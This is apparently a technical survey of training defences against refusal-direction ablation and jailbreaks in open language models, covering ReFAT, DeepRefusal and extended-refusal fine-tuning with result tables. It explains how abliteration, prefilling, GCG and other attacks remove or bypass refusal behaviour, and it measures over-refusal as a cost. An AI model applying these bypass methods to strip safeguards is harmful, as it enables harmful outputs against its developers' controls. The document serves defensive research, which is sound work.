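Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another standard set, and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. Their most useful comparison is with plain refusal training, which uses the same data but never removes the direction. They also trained models with R2D2, which uses a continually updated pool of GCG prompts, and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the input embeddings. The table gives the attack success rates under ablation.

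| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not trained |
| CAT | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT has by far the lowest rate on every model. Compared with refusal training on the same data, removing the direction during training lowers the rate by a further 40 points on Llama, 49 on Mistral and 25 on Gemma. On Gemma, refusal training alone accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement, so a comparison with the undefended model would overstate what ReFAT adds.

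Ablation still has some effect on the defended models. Without an attack, the ReFAT versions of Mistral and Gemma comply with 5.8% and 5.2% of harmful requests, and ablation raises these rates to about 20%. For Llama, the rate rises only from 7.6% to 10.4%.

The low figure for Llama calls for some caution, because a stronger attack might well exceed 10.4%. Ablation was much less effective against the undefended Llama here than in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The attack also uses each layer's own direction, whereas standard ablation applies the single most effective direction at every layer. The paper does not specify whether the directions came from the defended or the undefended weights, and the previous section showed that this choice can matter a lot. The defended weights seem more likely, since the training takes care to track the direction as it changes.

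Under ablation, the undefended Llama opens with something like "A challenging task!" and then gives instructions. The ReFAT version opens in the same breezy tone, but then declines or explains why the request is harmful. Ablation removes the ReFAT model's stock refusal opening but doesn't stop it from refusing, at least in the few replies that the paper prints. A measure based only on the first words of a reply would count these refusals as failures.

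ReFAT models may also have learned to refuse whenever their activations show traces of a removed direction, because training removes a direction only on harmful requests. Such a model would be of little use to an attacker, since after ablation it would refuse benign requests too. But the protection could fail if a different removal method left different traces. Researchers could test for this by ablating a ReFAT model and counting how many benign requests it still answers. Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal only without ablation.

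### Results against jailbreak prompts

If jailbreaks work largely by lowering the refusal signal, training without that signal should also protect against prompts the model never saw in training, and to a considerable extent it does. The next table gives the jailbreak success rates for the undefended model, refusal training and ReFAT, in that order.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
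|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3% | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6% | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5% | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8% | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9% | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5% | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5% |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5% | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5% | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9% |

The clearest evidence comes from GCG attacks. Refusal training hardly reduces their success, while ReFAT cuts it by half on Llama and by about three quarters or more on the other two models. I think removing the refusal signal during training teaches the models something that extra refusals do not.

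ReFAT's advantage over other adversarial training methods is smaller here than under ablation. On Llama, CAT and latent adversarial training both resist GCG slightly better than ReFAT, with attack success rates of 11.8% and 9.1%, respectively. The comparison does not include circuit breakers, although ReFAT uses their training data.

### Ability and over-refusal

The defence reduces the models' usefulness in ordinary use only slightly. The XSTest column shows how many of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts each model answered, averaged over the three judges.

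| Model | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, ReFAT | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.9 | 65.2 | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 58.2 | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.2% | 88.7% |

The largest loss is Mistral's four-point drop on XSTest, to 88.4%. Plain refusal training lowers Mistral's score to the same level, so the refusal data seem to cause the drop, and removing the direction adds nothing to it. MT-Bench scores fall by 0.07 to 0.26 points.

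The XSTest figures probably overstate somewhat how well all the trained models perform, because the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which a model should refuse. The ReFAT versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma refused 0, 2 and 6. The CAT versions of Mistral and Gemma refused 11 and 15.

### The cost of training

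The compute needed for training depends mostly on how many times data pass through the network. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes how to change the weights or a perturbation. The last column is calculated from the number of passes per training step that Yu and colleagues report.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, relative to ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
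| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CAT and latent adversarial training | 11 | 11 | 8.8 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 1,029 |

The ReFAT paper says its method needs 1,700 times fewer total forward and backward passes than R2D2. That figure matches the ratio for forward passes alone (2,566 / 1.5 ≈ 1,711). Counting both kinds of pass, the ratio is about 1,030, or about 740 if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb. The claimed tenfold saving over CAT and latent adversarial training is closer to ninefold.

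The error makes no practical difference, because R2D2 needs so much compute that any of these ratios would rule it out for most developers. ReFAT's small overhead compared with plain refusal training matters more. The extra half of a forward pass matches the re-estimation schedule, which adds 64 prompts to every four batches of 32, or 128 training examples. Gemma's batches held only 8 examples, so its overhead was presumably larger than the figure in the table, though still modest.

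### Failures in other languages and registers

Some GCG prompts still broke the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues noticed that these prompts often made the model respond in a style very different from the plain English instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction. In one of their two examples, the model apologises in Italian and then supplies attack code. In the other, it uses slangy English, calling the user "bro", to explain how to exploit a server flaw.

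They suggest computing the direction from prompts in more languages and styles. This could plausibly help, because a difference in means reflects only the prompts used to compute it, and a model trained to refuse without the English direction may still depend on a somewhat different one in Italian. But the paper gives only two examples of such failures and no success rates by language, so it is unclear how common they are. The weakness could matter for ablation as well as for prompts, since an attacker can also choose which prompts to compute the direction from. Brugere and colleagues make this objection to ReFAT and similar defences, arguing that the training leaves harmful and benign activations separable, so a new estimate can still yield a usable direction.

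Other groups have had trouble confirming ReFAT's results. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce the reported numbers. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper with different training data, and their version scored lower than no defense on five of eight models.

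## DeepRefusal: removing the direction at random during training

DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues introduced in September 2025, resembles ReFAT in training a model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. ReFAT re-estimates its directions as the weights change, whereas DeepRefusal computes a single direction before training and keeps it fixed. It then removes that direction at random layers and token positions, including positions inside the reply, so the model has to rebuild its refusal after losing part of the signal. Some of the training replies also begin with harmful text, and the model has to break off and refuse.

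### Shallow alignment

The harmful beginnings address a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues call shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began its replies to 96.1% of their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Later in a reply, the chat model behaves much like its base model, which has had no safety training.

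Qi and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities move further apart. They fed the same harmful replies to chat models and their base models, and the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

They also started the base models' replies with the opening of a refusal and let the models continue. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies from the Llama-2-7B base model fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts like a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get good results just by making a few opening words more likely.

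The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x shows why this is fragile:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is 1. But in a prefilling attack, someone who runs the model can write the first token for it, so only the second factor matters. This attack succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time with 5 harmful tokens and 57.0% with 40.

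Ordinary training data do little to prevent this. People who write example replies do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model so rarely begins a harmful reply that training seldom penalises it for continuing one. Qi and colleagues therefore built examples with a harmful request, the start of a harmful reply and then a refusal. Fine-tuning on 256 of them, mixed with benign data, cut the success rate of 40-token prefilling from 57.0% to 4.5%.

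*ShallowDefend* (2026) also describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it deliberately keeps the safety decision early in the response and replaces the refusal phrase with a short assessment of the request.

### The update and the loss

Xie and colleagues choose among the candidate directions using two tests on separate validation prompts. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. They use the chosen direction, r̂, at every layer and throughout training.

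The method then draws two kinds of random variable. Q_l decides whether layer l is affected at all, and M_l,t decides whether token t is affected within that layer. Both are Bernoulli variables, which equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The update is

h′ = h − Q_l · M_l,t · r̂r̂ᵀh

DeepRefusal removes the direction only where both variables are 1, which happens with probability p². Xie and colleagues chose p = 0.5, so it removes the direction at a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2) a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same. If the next layer's modules then add (3, 0.5), the stream moves from (0, 2) to (3, 2.5), which restores part of the refusal signal.

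Restoring the old signal in this way would not help against abliteration. But at p = 0.5 each token loses the direction at one layer in four on average, so a restored signal is soon removed again, which encourages the model to learn to refuse by other means. The pseudocode removes the direction from the outputs of the attention module and the MLP as well as from the residual stream.

The loss combines refusals with ordinary answers:

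loss = −α · log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful reply)
 − (1 − α) · log P(helpful answer | benign request)

The random removal applies to both terms. The weight α is 0.2, as in Qi and colleagues' work, and k varies between 20 and 25. Qi and colleagues varied k more widely, using no harmful prefix half the time and 1 to 100 tokens otherwise. Xie and colleagues also train on harmful requests that the model should refuse from the first word, although their formula has no separate term for these.

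Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal also removes the direction on benign requests, because the second term includes the removal. If the DeepRefusal code follows the formula, the model cannot learn to refuse just because the direction is missing, and it should still answer benign questions after abliteration. Xie and colleagues did not test this.

### Results under ablation

Training used 2,000 harmful examples from the circuit-breaker data, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One pass with low-rank adapters took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. The comparison that isolates the random removal is refusal training with harmful prefixes, which uses the same data but leaves the activations alone. These are the attack success rates on about 500 requests:

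| Model | Undefended | Refusal training with harmful prefixes | DeepRefusal | DeepRefusal, old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

The first three columns of figures use a direction estimated on the model under attack. The last uses the direction from the undefended model.

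On Llama-3 and Gemma, DeepRefusal nearly eliminates the attack, whichever direction the attacker uses. Circuit breakers did far worse on both models, judged by the higher of their two attack success rates. On Llama-2, DeepRefusal fully withstands removal of the old direction, but an attacker who measures the direction again on the defended weights succeeds 36.9% of the time. Training removes only the old direction, and nothing in the loss stops the model from moving its refusal signal to a new one, which seems to be roughly what happened.

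The results for Mistral-7B add little. Xie and colleagues report ablation only with a direction taken from a refusal-trained version of the model, not with the model's own direction. DeepRefusal reduced that attack's success rate to 0.0%, but refusal training with harmful prefixes had already reduced it to 4.0%.

### Other attacks and general ability

DeepRefusal also resists most prompt-based attacks. On Llama-3, it reduced the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a code-completion task, from 87.1% to 0.2%. On Mistral, the rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%, far less than the overall reduction of about 95% that Xie and colleagues claim.

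They also tried harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, which is relevant because some of the attacks that broke ReFAT drew replies in Italian or slang. On Llama-3, attack success rates fell from 20–29% to below 1% in every language, though these tests did not involve ablation.

Llama-3 keeps most of its general knowledge and math ability after DeepRefusal training, losing 0.2 points on MMLU and 3 points on GSM8K. Conversation quality drops more. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, Llama-3 falls from 6.89 to 5.94 and the other models lose 0.4 to 0.9 points. Most of that loss also appears with plain refusal training, so removing the direction at random is probably not the main cause.

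### How often to remove the direction

Raising p makes the training harsher. Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B. The second column below is p², and the over-refusal figures come from 200 harmless prompts.

| p | Share of positions affected | Ablation, own direction | Ablation, old direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 56.6% | 22.0% |
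| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 11.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 49.5% |

As p rises, ablating the old direction gradually becomes less effective, while ablating the defended model's own direction remains almost fully effective up to p = 0.3 and then abruptly loses its effect. The defended Llama-3 at p = 0.3 is much like the defended Llama-2 at p = 0.5, in that ablating the old direction hardly works but ablating the model's own direction does. A higher p might therefore have improved the Llama-2 result, but Xie and colleagues varied p only on Llama-3.

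It is unclear why the new direction stops working at 0.5. One possibility is that the rebuilt signal points in different directions at different layers. Standard ablation removes the same vector at every layer, so it would remove such a signal at the layer where the attacker measured it but miss much of it at other layers.

A high p increases over-refusal. At p = 1 the model never trains with the direction present, although the direction will be present in normal use. Training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous therefore cannot keep the original refusal signal low on those prompts, and the model probably ends up with two mechanisms, either of which can trigger a refusal. The increase in over-refusal from 20.0% to 28.5% is only about twice its standard error with 200 prompts, but the rise to 49.5% is clear. Xie and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate for the undefended model,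 so the total increase caused by the defence is unknown.

DeepRefusal's effect on over-refusal also varies between models. Compared with refusal training that uses harmful prefixes, it lowers over-refusal from 43.0% to 21.5% on Llama-2 and from 36.0% to 8.5% on Mistral. On Gemma, the two methods differ little.

For Llama-3 at p = 0.5, the paper gives ablation figures of 0.2% in the main results and 3.3% in the test of p. They may come from separate training runs. Both are far below 92.5%, but the difference matters somewhat because p = 0.5 is just past the point where the defence starts to work. Xie and colleagues repeated only the GCG attack with different random seeds, so the paper doesn't show how often a new training run at p = 0.5 would fail to produce a working defence.

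### What each component contributes

The component tests, also on Llama-3-8B, separate the effect of the harmful prefixes from that of the random removal. They also include two variants, one that gives each layer its own fixed direction and one that re-computes the directions during training, as ReFAT does.

| Version | Ablation | Prefilling | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.5% | 86.8% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
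| Harmful prefixes only | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Random removal only | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Both, layer-wise directions | 77.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 6.7% |
| Both, re-computed directions | 75.8% | 76.2% | 14.0% | 7.5% |

Training with harmful prefixes protects against prefilling but does little against ablation, while random removal does the reverse. A developer who wants to stop people with access to the weights needs both defenses, since anyone who can abliterate a model can also prefill its replies. GCG's success rate falls below its rate against the undefended model only when the two are combined, though Xie and colleagues ran it on at most 100 requests and the rates varied by several points between seeds.

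### Fixed or re-computed directions

The last row of the table conflicts with ReFAT's results. Yu and colleagues re-compute their directions every four steps and report that ablation success on Llama-3-8B falls to 10.4%. When Xie and colleagues re-computed theirs, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time. They attribute this to re-computed directions being unstable and often failing the two selection tests. Training would then remove something other than the direction that controls refusal, so the model would never have to refuse without that direction.

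However, a refusal direction computed in advance may be out of date well before the end of even a single training pass. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models during ordinary instruction tuning and found that it drifted steadily, with the largest shift early in training. The Llama-2 result, where the old direction fails and a new one works, is consistent with such drift.

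The 75.8% result is weak evidence against re-computing itself. The variant with fixed layer-wise directions fails just as badly, at 77.4%, and ReFAT also uses a separate direction for each layer. If Xie and colleagues copied both features, their two failed variants share a cause unrelated to whether the direction is fixed. The model could have learned to refuse without each layer's own direction while still relying, at other layers, on the single direction that the attack removes.

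The re-computed variant seems to have another problem. Prefilling succeeds against it 76.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a model trained on harmful prefixes without any removal. The re-computed variant may have been trained without the prefixes, or the changing directions may have disrupted training more generally. Missing prefixes alone could not explain its ablation result, because the version trained with only random removal also lacked them and resisted ablation completely. But the variant fails against prefilling, which the prefixes should have prevented, so it is a poor basis for judging the effect of re-computing the direction.

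ReFAT removes the signal from most layers at once, but only in half of its training steps, while DeepRefusal removes it from a random quarter of the positions at every step. A noisy estimate may do enough damage to be useful under ReFAT's schedule but too little under DeepRefusal's.

It is also possible that ReFAT itself would fail Xie and colleagues' test, which did not include it as a baseline. Yu and colleagues' attack was much weaker even against the undefended Llama-3, and it removes a separate direction at each layer, as their training does. Both papers therefore test their defence with an attack close to the one used in training. On GCG, which does not closely resemble either paper's training, the re-computed variant scores 14.0% and ReFAT 13.3%. The requests and judges differ, so the similar scores may be a coincidence, but the two papers may disagree only about ablation.

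Later work suggests that re-computing the direction during training can succeed. Kuo and colleagues simulate a fresh ablation at every training step in abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), and their defence still lowers the attack's success. Brugere and colleagues tested ART and their own reconstruction of ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B. After standard ablation, the harm score was 0.80 for the undefended model, 0.73 for ReFAT and 0.16 for ART. Both defences update the direction as it moves, but only ART works well in this test, so how a method estimates and removes the direction probably matters more than whether it updates the estimate. A direct test would train DeepRefusal unchanged, except that it would repeat the careful selection of a single direction at intervals during training.

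### Other ways of constructing the direction

A defence trained against one vector might be robust only to that vector, so Xie and colleagues also attacked the defended Llama-3-8B with directions built in other ways. One method, SCAV, fits a flat boundary between harmful and benign activations and uses the direction perpendicular to it. Two others, from work that describes refusal as a cone containing many directions, produce directions that are orthogonal to or independent of one another.

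| Construction | Undefended | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, attacked model | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| Difference in means, undefended model | 92.5% | 0.4% |
| Orthogonal directions from a cone | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Independent directions from a cone | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| SCAV | 66.9% | 1.3% |

The tests with orthogonal directions are the most persuasive, because these directions break the undefended model almost as reliably as the difference in means does, and DeepRefusal still blocks them. But Xie and colleagues do not say whether they derived the last three kinds of direction from the defended or the undefended model. *Fool's Gold* stresses that such tests mislead unless testers re-derive the attack from the defended model, and the Llama-2 results show how large the difference can be. Llama-2 would also have been the more informative model for these tests, because an attacker already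 has a direction that partly works on it.

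## Extended refusals and the attempt to spread refusal across directions

Unlike ReFAT and DeepRefusal, which interfere with a model's activations during training, extended-refusal fine-tuning changes only the text that the model learns to write. Abu Shairah and colleagues, who proposed it in May 2025, train the model to answer a harmful request with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. In their example, the request is for ways to spoof email addresses for phishing. The model learns to explain what email spoofing is, apologise and decline, and add that phishing is illegal and leads to identity theft and financial loss.

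Abu Shairah and colleagues suspect that ablation works because brief, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, where an attacker can easily find it. Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, opens with almost the same sentence whether the request is about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, organised shoplifting or breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet. Their method uses longer and richer refusals, which should spread the signal over many directions if this is right, so that removing one leaves the rest.

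### Training data and attack

The training set has 10,000 examples. Abu Shairah and colleagues took 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections and had GPT-4o write an extended refusal to each. The other 5,711 examples are ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which keep the model useful. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and two Qwen2.5 models on this mixture, without any special loss or intervention.

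The attack re-estimates the refusal direction on the defended model, tries the candidates from every layer and token position, and keeps the most effective one that leaves at least 70% of replies coherent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this threshold excluded every candidate from two token positions.

A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, then scored the replies to 550 harmful questions from CatQA, a separate collection that covers many categories of harm.

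| Model | Undefended, after ablation | Extended refusals, before ablation | Extended refusals, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% refused | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The judge labels replies safe or unsafe, so an incoherent reply probably counts as a refusal. This could explain only a small part of the result. Even if every incoherent reply were labeled safe, 81.8% of Llama-2's replies, 89.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's and 92.9% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's would still be coherent and safe.

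The choice of judge matters a little more than Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest. They also scored the defended models with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, and reported that the two judges differed by at most 4 points. But their figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B are 96.7% and 89.3%, a gap of 7.4 points, which moves that model from the best of the three to the worst. Both judges still score all three models far above their undefended versions.

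The larger gap in the evidence is that Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a control model on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts, so the table cannot separate the effect of the longer format from that of extra refusal training. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that extra training alone would not be enough for Llama-2, since ablation still succeeded 73.3% of the time after it. But on Gemma-7B, Yu and colleagues attributed about two thirds of ReFAT's improvement to plain refusal training, so the control could matter for other models.

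The evidence for extended refusals is also narrow. According to Brugere and colleagues, who catalogued the original tests of each defence, the method was tested against only one attack on the weights, with no competing defences and no repeated training runs. They did not include it in their own comparison either.

### Effects on ability

Each cell in the next table gives three values, for the undefended model, the extended-refusal model, and the extended-refusal model after ablation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (here, 1,000 passages from the web), so lower is better.

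| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.5 / 46.4 / 41.8 | 14.1 / 16.7 / 20.1 | 100 / 100 / 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 / 65.0 / 64.5 | 21.6 / 23.7 / 25.4 | 100 / 100 / 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9 / 59.6 / 54.4 | 24.1 / 26.7 / 49.5 | 100 / 100 / 96.2% |

The defence lowers MMLU by about one point and raises perplexity by two or three. Ablating the defended model usually does more damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, loses another five points on MMLU and its perplexity nearly doubles, whereas ablation barely affects the undefended version.

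Abu Shairah and colleagues take this damage as a sign that refusal has become intertwined with the model's general abilities. They also found that candidate directions that lowered refusal more tended to lower ability more. But Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit this account well. Ablating the defended version lowers its MMLU score by only half a point, compared with 1.6 points for the undefended version, and it still refuses 90.9% of requests. The removed direction seems to matter little for either refusal or general ability in that model, as one would expect if the attack had picked a poor direction.

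The training may also have made the models refuse harmless requests. The benign examples are all ordinary instructions and include none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Yu et al. and Xie et al. added to their training data. A model could fit this data by refusing any request that mentions a weapon or a drug, and Abu Shairah et al. did not measure over-refusal.

The wording of refusals may affect this. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim trained models on the reasons for refusing, with and without a stock refusal statement. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests. Adding a fixed opening raised false refusals even when the opening had nothing to do with safety, so repetition seems to encourage superficial associations. Extended refusals contain a reason but keep the explicit refusal, so the effect could go either way.

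### What spreading has to mean

A signal can involve many dimensions and still be removed by ablating a single direction. Suppose benign prompts sit at (0, 0) and every harmful prompt shifts the activation by (4, 3). The signal occupies both coordinates, but all of it lies along one direction, r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out r̂ turns (4, 3) into (0, 0), which makes the harmful prompts indistinguishable from the benign ones.

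Redundancy within each prompt does not help. Even if the model refuses whenever either coordinate is above 2, the difference in means still captures both coordinates, and one projection removes them both.

The outcome changes when different harmful prompts shift in different directions. Suppose half of them shift by (4, 0) and the other half by (0, 4). The average shift is (2, 2), so the attacker removes the direction (1, 1)/√2:

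(4, 0) becomes (2, −2)
(0, 4) becomes (−2, 2)

Every harmful prompt keeps about 71% of its original distance from the benign ones. Computing a second difference in means wouldn't give the attacker another direction to remove, because the average of (2, −2) and (−2, 2) is (0, 0), the same as the benign mean.

Whether the model still refuses depends on how its later layers use what remains. If they trigger refusal when the sum of the coordinates is large, ablation stops the model from refusing, because both sums are now 0. If they trigger refusal when either coordinate is at least 2, the model still refuses. Robustness therefore requires that different harmful prompts shift the model's activations in different directions, and that later layers can trigger refusal based on any one of those directions.

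The shifts do not have to be at right angles. For two equally large groups of harmful prompts whose shifts have the same length and a cosine of c between them, the projection leaves this fraction of each shift:

remaining fraction = √((1 − c)/2)

At c = 0, this gives the 71% in the example. Half the shift remains at c = 0.5, and only 22% at c = 0.9. More of the shift would remain with more groups, about 95% for ten groups at right angles to one another. The defence therefore depends on how much the shifts differ between harmful prompts.

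### Whether extended refusals spread the signal

To explain their results, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and average benign activations in each model's final hidden states.

| Model | Undefended, before ablation | Undefended, after | Extended refusals, before | Extended refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 112.01 | 83.28 | 74.64 | 60.99 |
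| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.88 | 66.99 | 79.59 | 71.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.25 | 47.46 | 75.02 | 64.98 |

Ablation shrinks the distance between class centres less in the defended models, and the researchers conclude that this preserved separation lets the models keep refusing. The Llama-2 results contradict that explanation. After ablation, the class centres are 60.99 apart with the defence and 83.28 apart without it, yet the defended model refuses 92.7% of requests and the undefended one 20.7%. The undefended model's centres are farther apart after ablation than the defended model's are even before it.

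Fine-tuning can change the overall scale of activations, so it might be fairer to compare the percentage of the distance lost. Llama-2's distance shrinks by 26% without the defence and 18% with it, which is a small difference compared with the 72-point difference in refusal rate.

The distance between class centres is also a poor measure of spreading. In the example with two groups, it falls to zero after ablation even though every harmful prompt remains distinct from the benign ones. A better test would compute a separate difference in means for each category of harm and compare the cosines between these vectors before and after extended-refusal training. If the training spreads the signal, the cosines should fall. Abu Shairah and colleagues report only one pair of centres per model.

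Another experiment supports the hypothesis better. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how refusal training shapes the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The training signal on the first token of the refusals largely explained the resulting direction. Repetitive openings went with a concentrated signal that was easy to remove, and varying the openings could make refusals harder to ablate.

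Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of all the shifts divided by the part along their strongest common direction. It equals 1 when the shift is (4, 3) for every harmful prompt, and 2 when the shift is (4, 0) for half the prompts and (0, 4) for the other half. Varied openings can raise the stable rank.

This suggests one reason extended refusals might work. A model that always begins with "I cannot" can move every harmful prompt towards the same next word. An extended refusal starts with an overview of the topic, so prompts about phishing and burglary have to lead to different first words. If this is why extended refusals work, varied openings would matter more than length or ethical reasoning, and short refusals with varied openings might work as well. The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters. It concerns how hard refusals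 are to remove, so it does not show that a model with varied refusals would resist every attack.

The defence might also work by delaying the refusal. Standard attacks measure the direction just before the reply begins, when an ordinary model is about to refuse but an extended-refusal model is about to write an overview. The difference in means may therefore capture the choice to write an overview and miss much of what later produces the refusal. Brugere and colleagues likewise describe the method as dispersing refusal over token positions, which is a different claim from dispersing it over directions. The model could use its own overview as a cue to refuse, since in training an explicit refusal always follows an overview of a harmful topic. If the defence works this way, the refusal could still depend on a single direction when it occurs.

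A controlled comparison could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would train four models on the same prompts: one with the original method, one with short, identical refusals, one with short, varied refusals, and one with extended refusals that all open with the same sentence.

### Several refusal directions in undefended models

Researchers have found many refusal directions in some undefended models, so those models should already resist ablation if having several directions made a model robust. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests.

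They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although in the higher-dimensional cones more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions.

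Removing any one of the many directions in a refusal cone is enough to weaken refusal, so the directions don't act as backups for one another. Suppose the model represents a harmful prompt as the point (4, 3) and refuses only when the two coordinates add up to more than 5. Removing the first coordinate leaves a sum of 3 and removing the second leaves 4, so either removal stops the refusal. Removing any direction between the two axes also stops it.

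This is partly because the search looks for directions whose removal stops refusal, so it would miss a true backup, which has no visible effect until the main mechanism is gone. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards answers they generated by ablating the ordinary difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

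Perpendicular directions can still depend on one another, because later layers combine them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the activations' alignment with a perpendicular one fell in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

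Several directions came close to passing this test and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect. On Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together made the attack more successful, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. This is the best evidence that refusal has partly separate mechanisms. Their separation offers little protection, however, because removing the difference in means alone already eliminates most refusals.

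*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* helps explain why a single direction has such a large effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including declining to help with crimes, saying a request is incomplete, and explaining that the model has no body. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

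But the largest differences are between refusals on safety grounds and the other kinds. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.917. By the formula above, removing their average would leave only about 20% of each. Harmful requests are therefore much closer to the example where every prompt shifts by (4, 3) than to the one with perpendicular groups. An attacker who wants help with crimes doesn't need to remove the direction for incomplete requests.

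Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often each one fires on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Nearly 90% of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 categories, so the directions appear to be different mixtures of mostly the same features. The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because if fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the prompts, the same tied features could fill the remaining places in every list.

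Their ablation results are a warning to anyone testing a defence. The next table shows the share of refusals that each ablation eliminated in three undefended models, on prompts from all 11 categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
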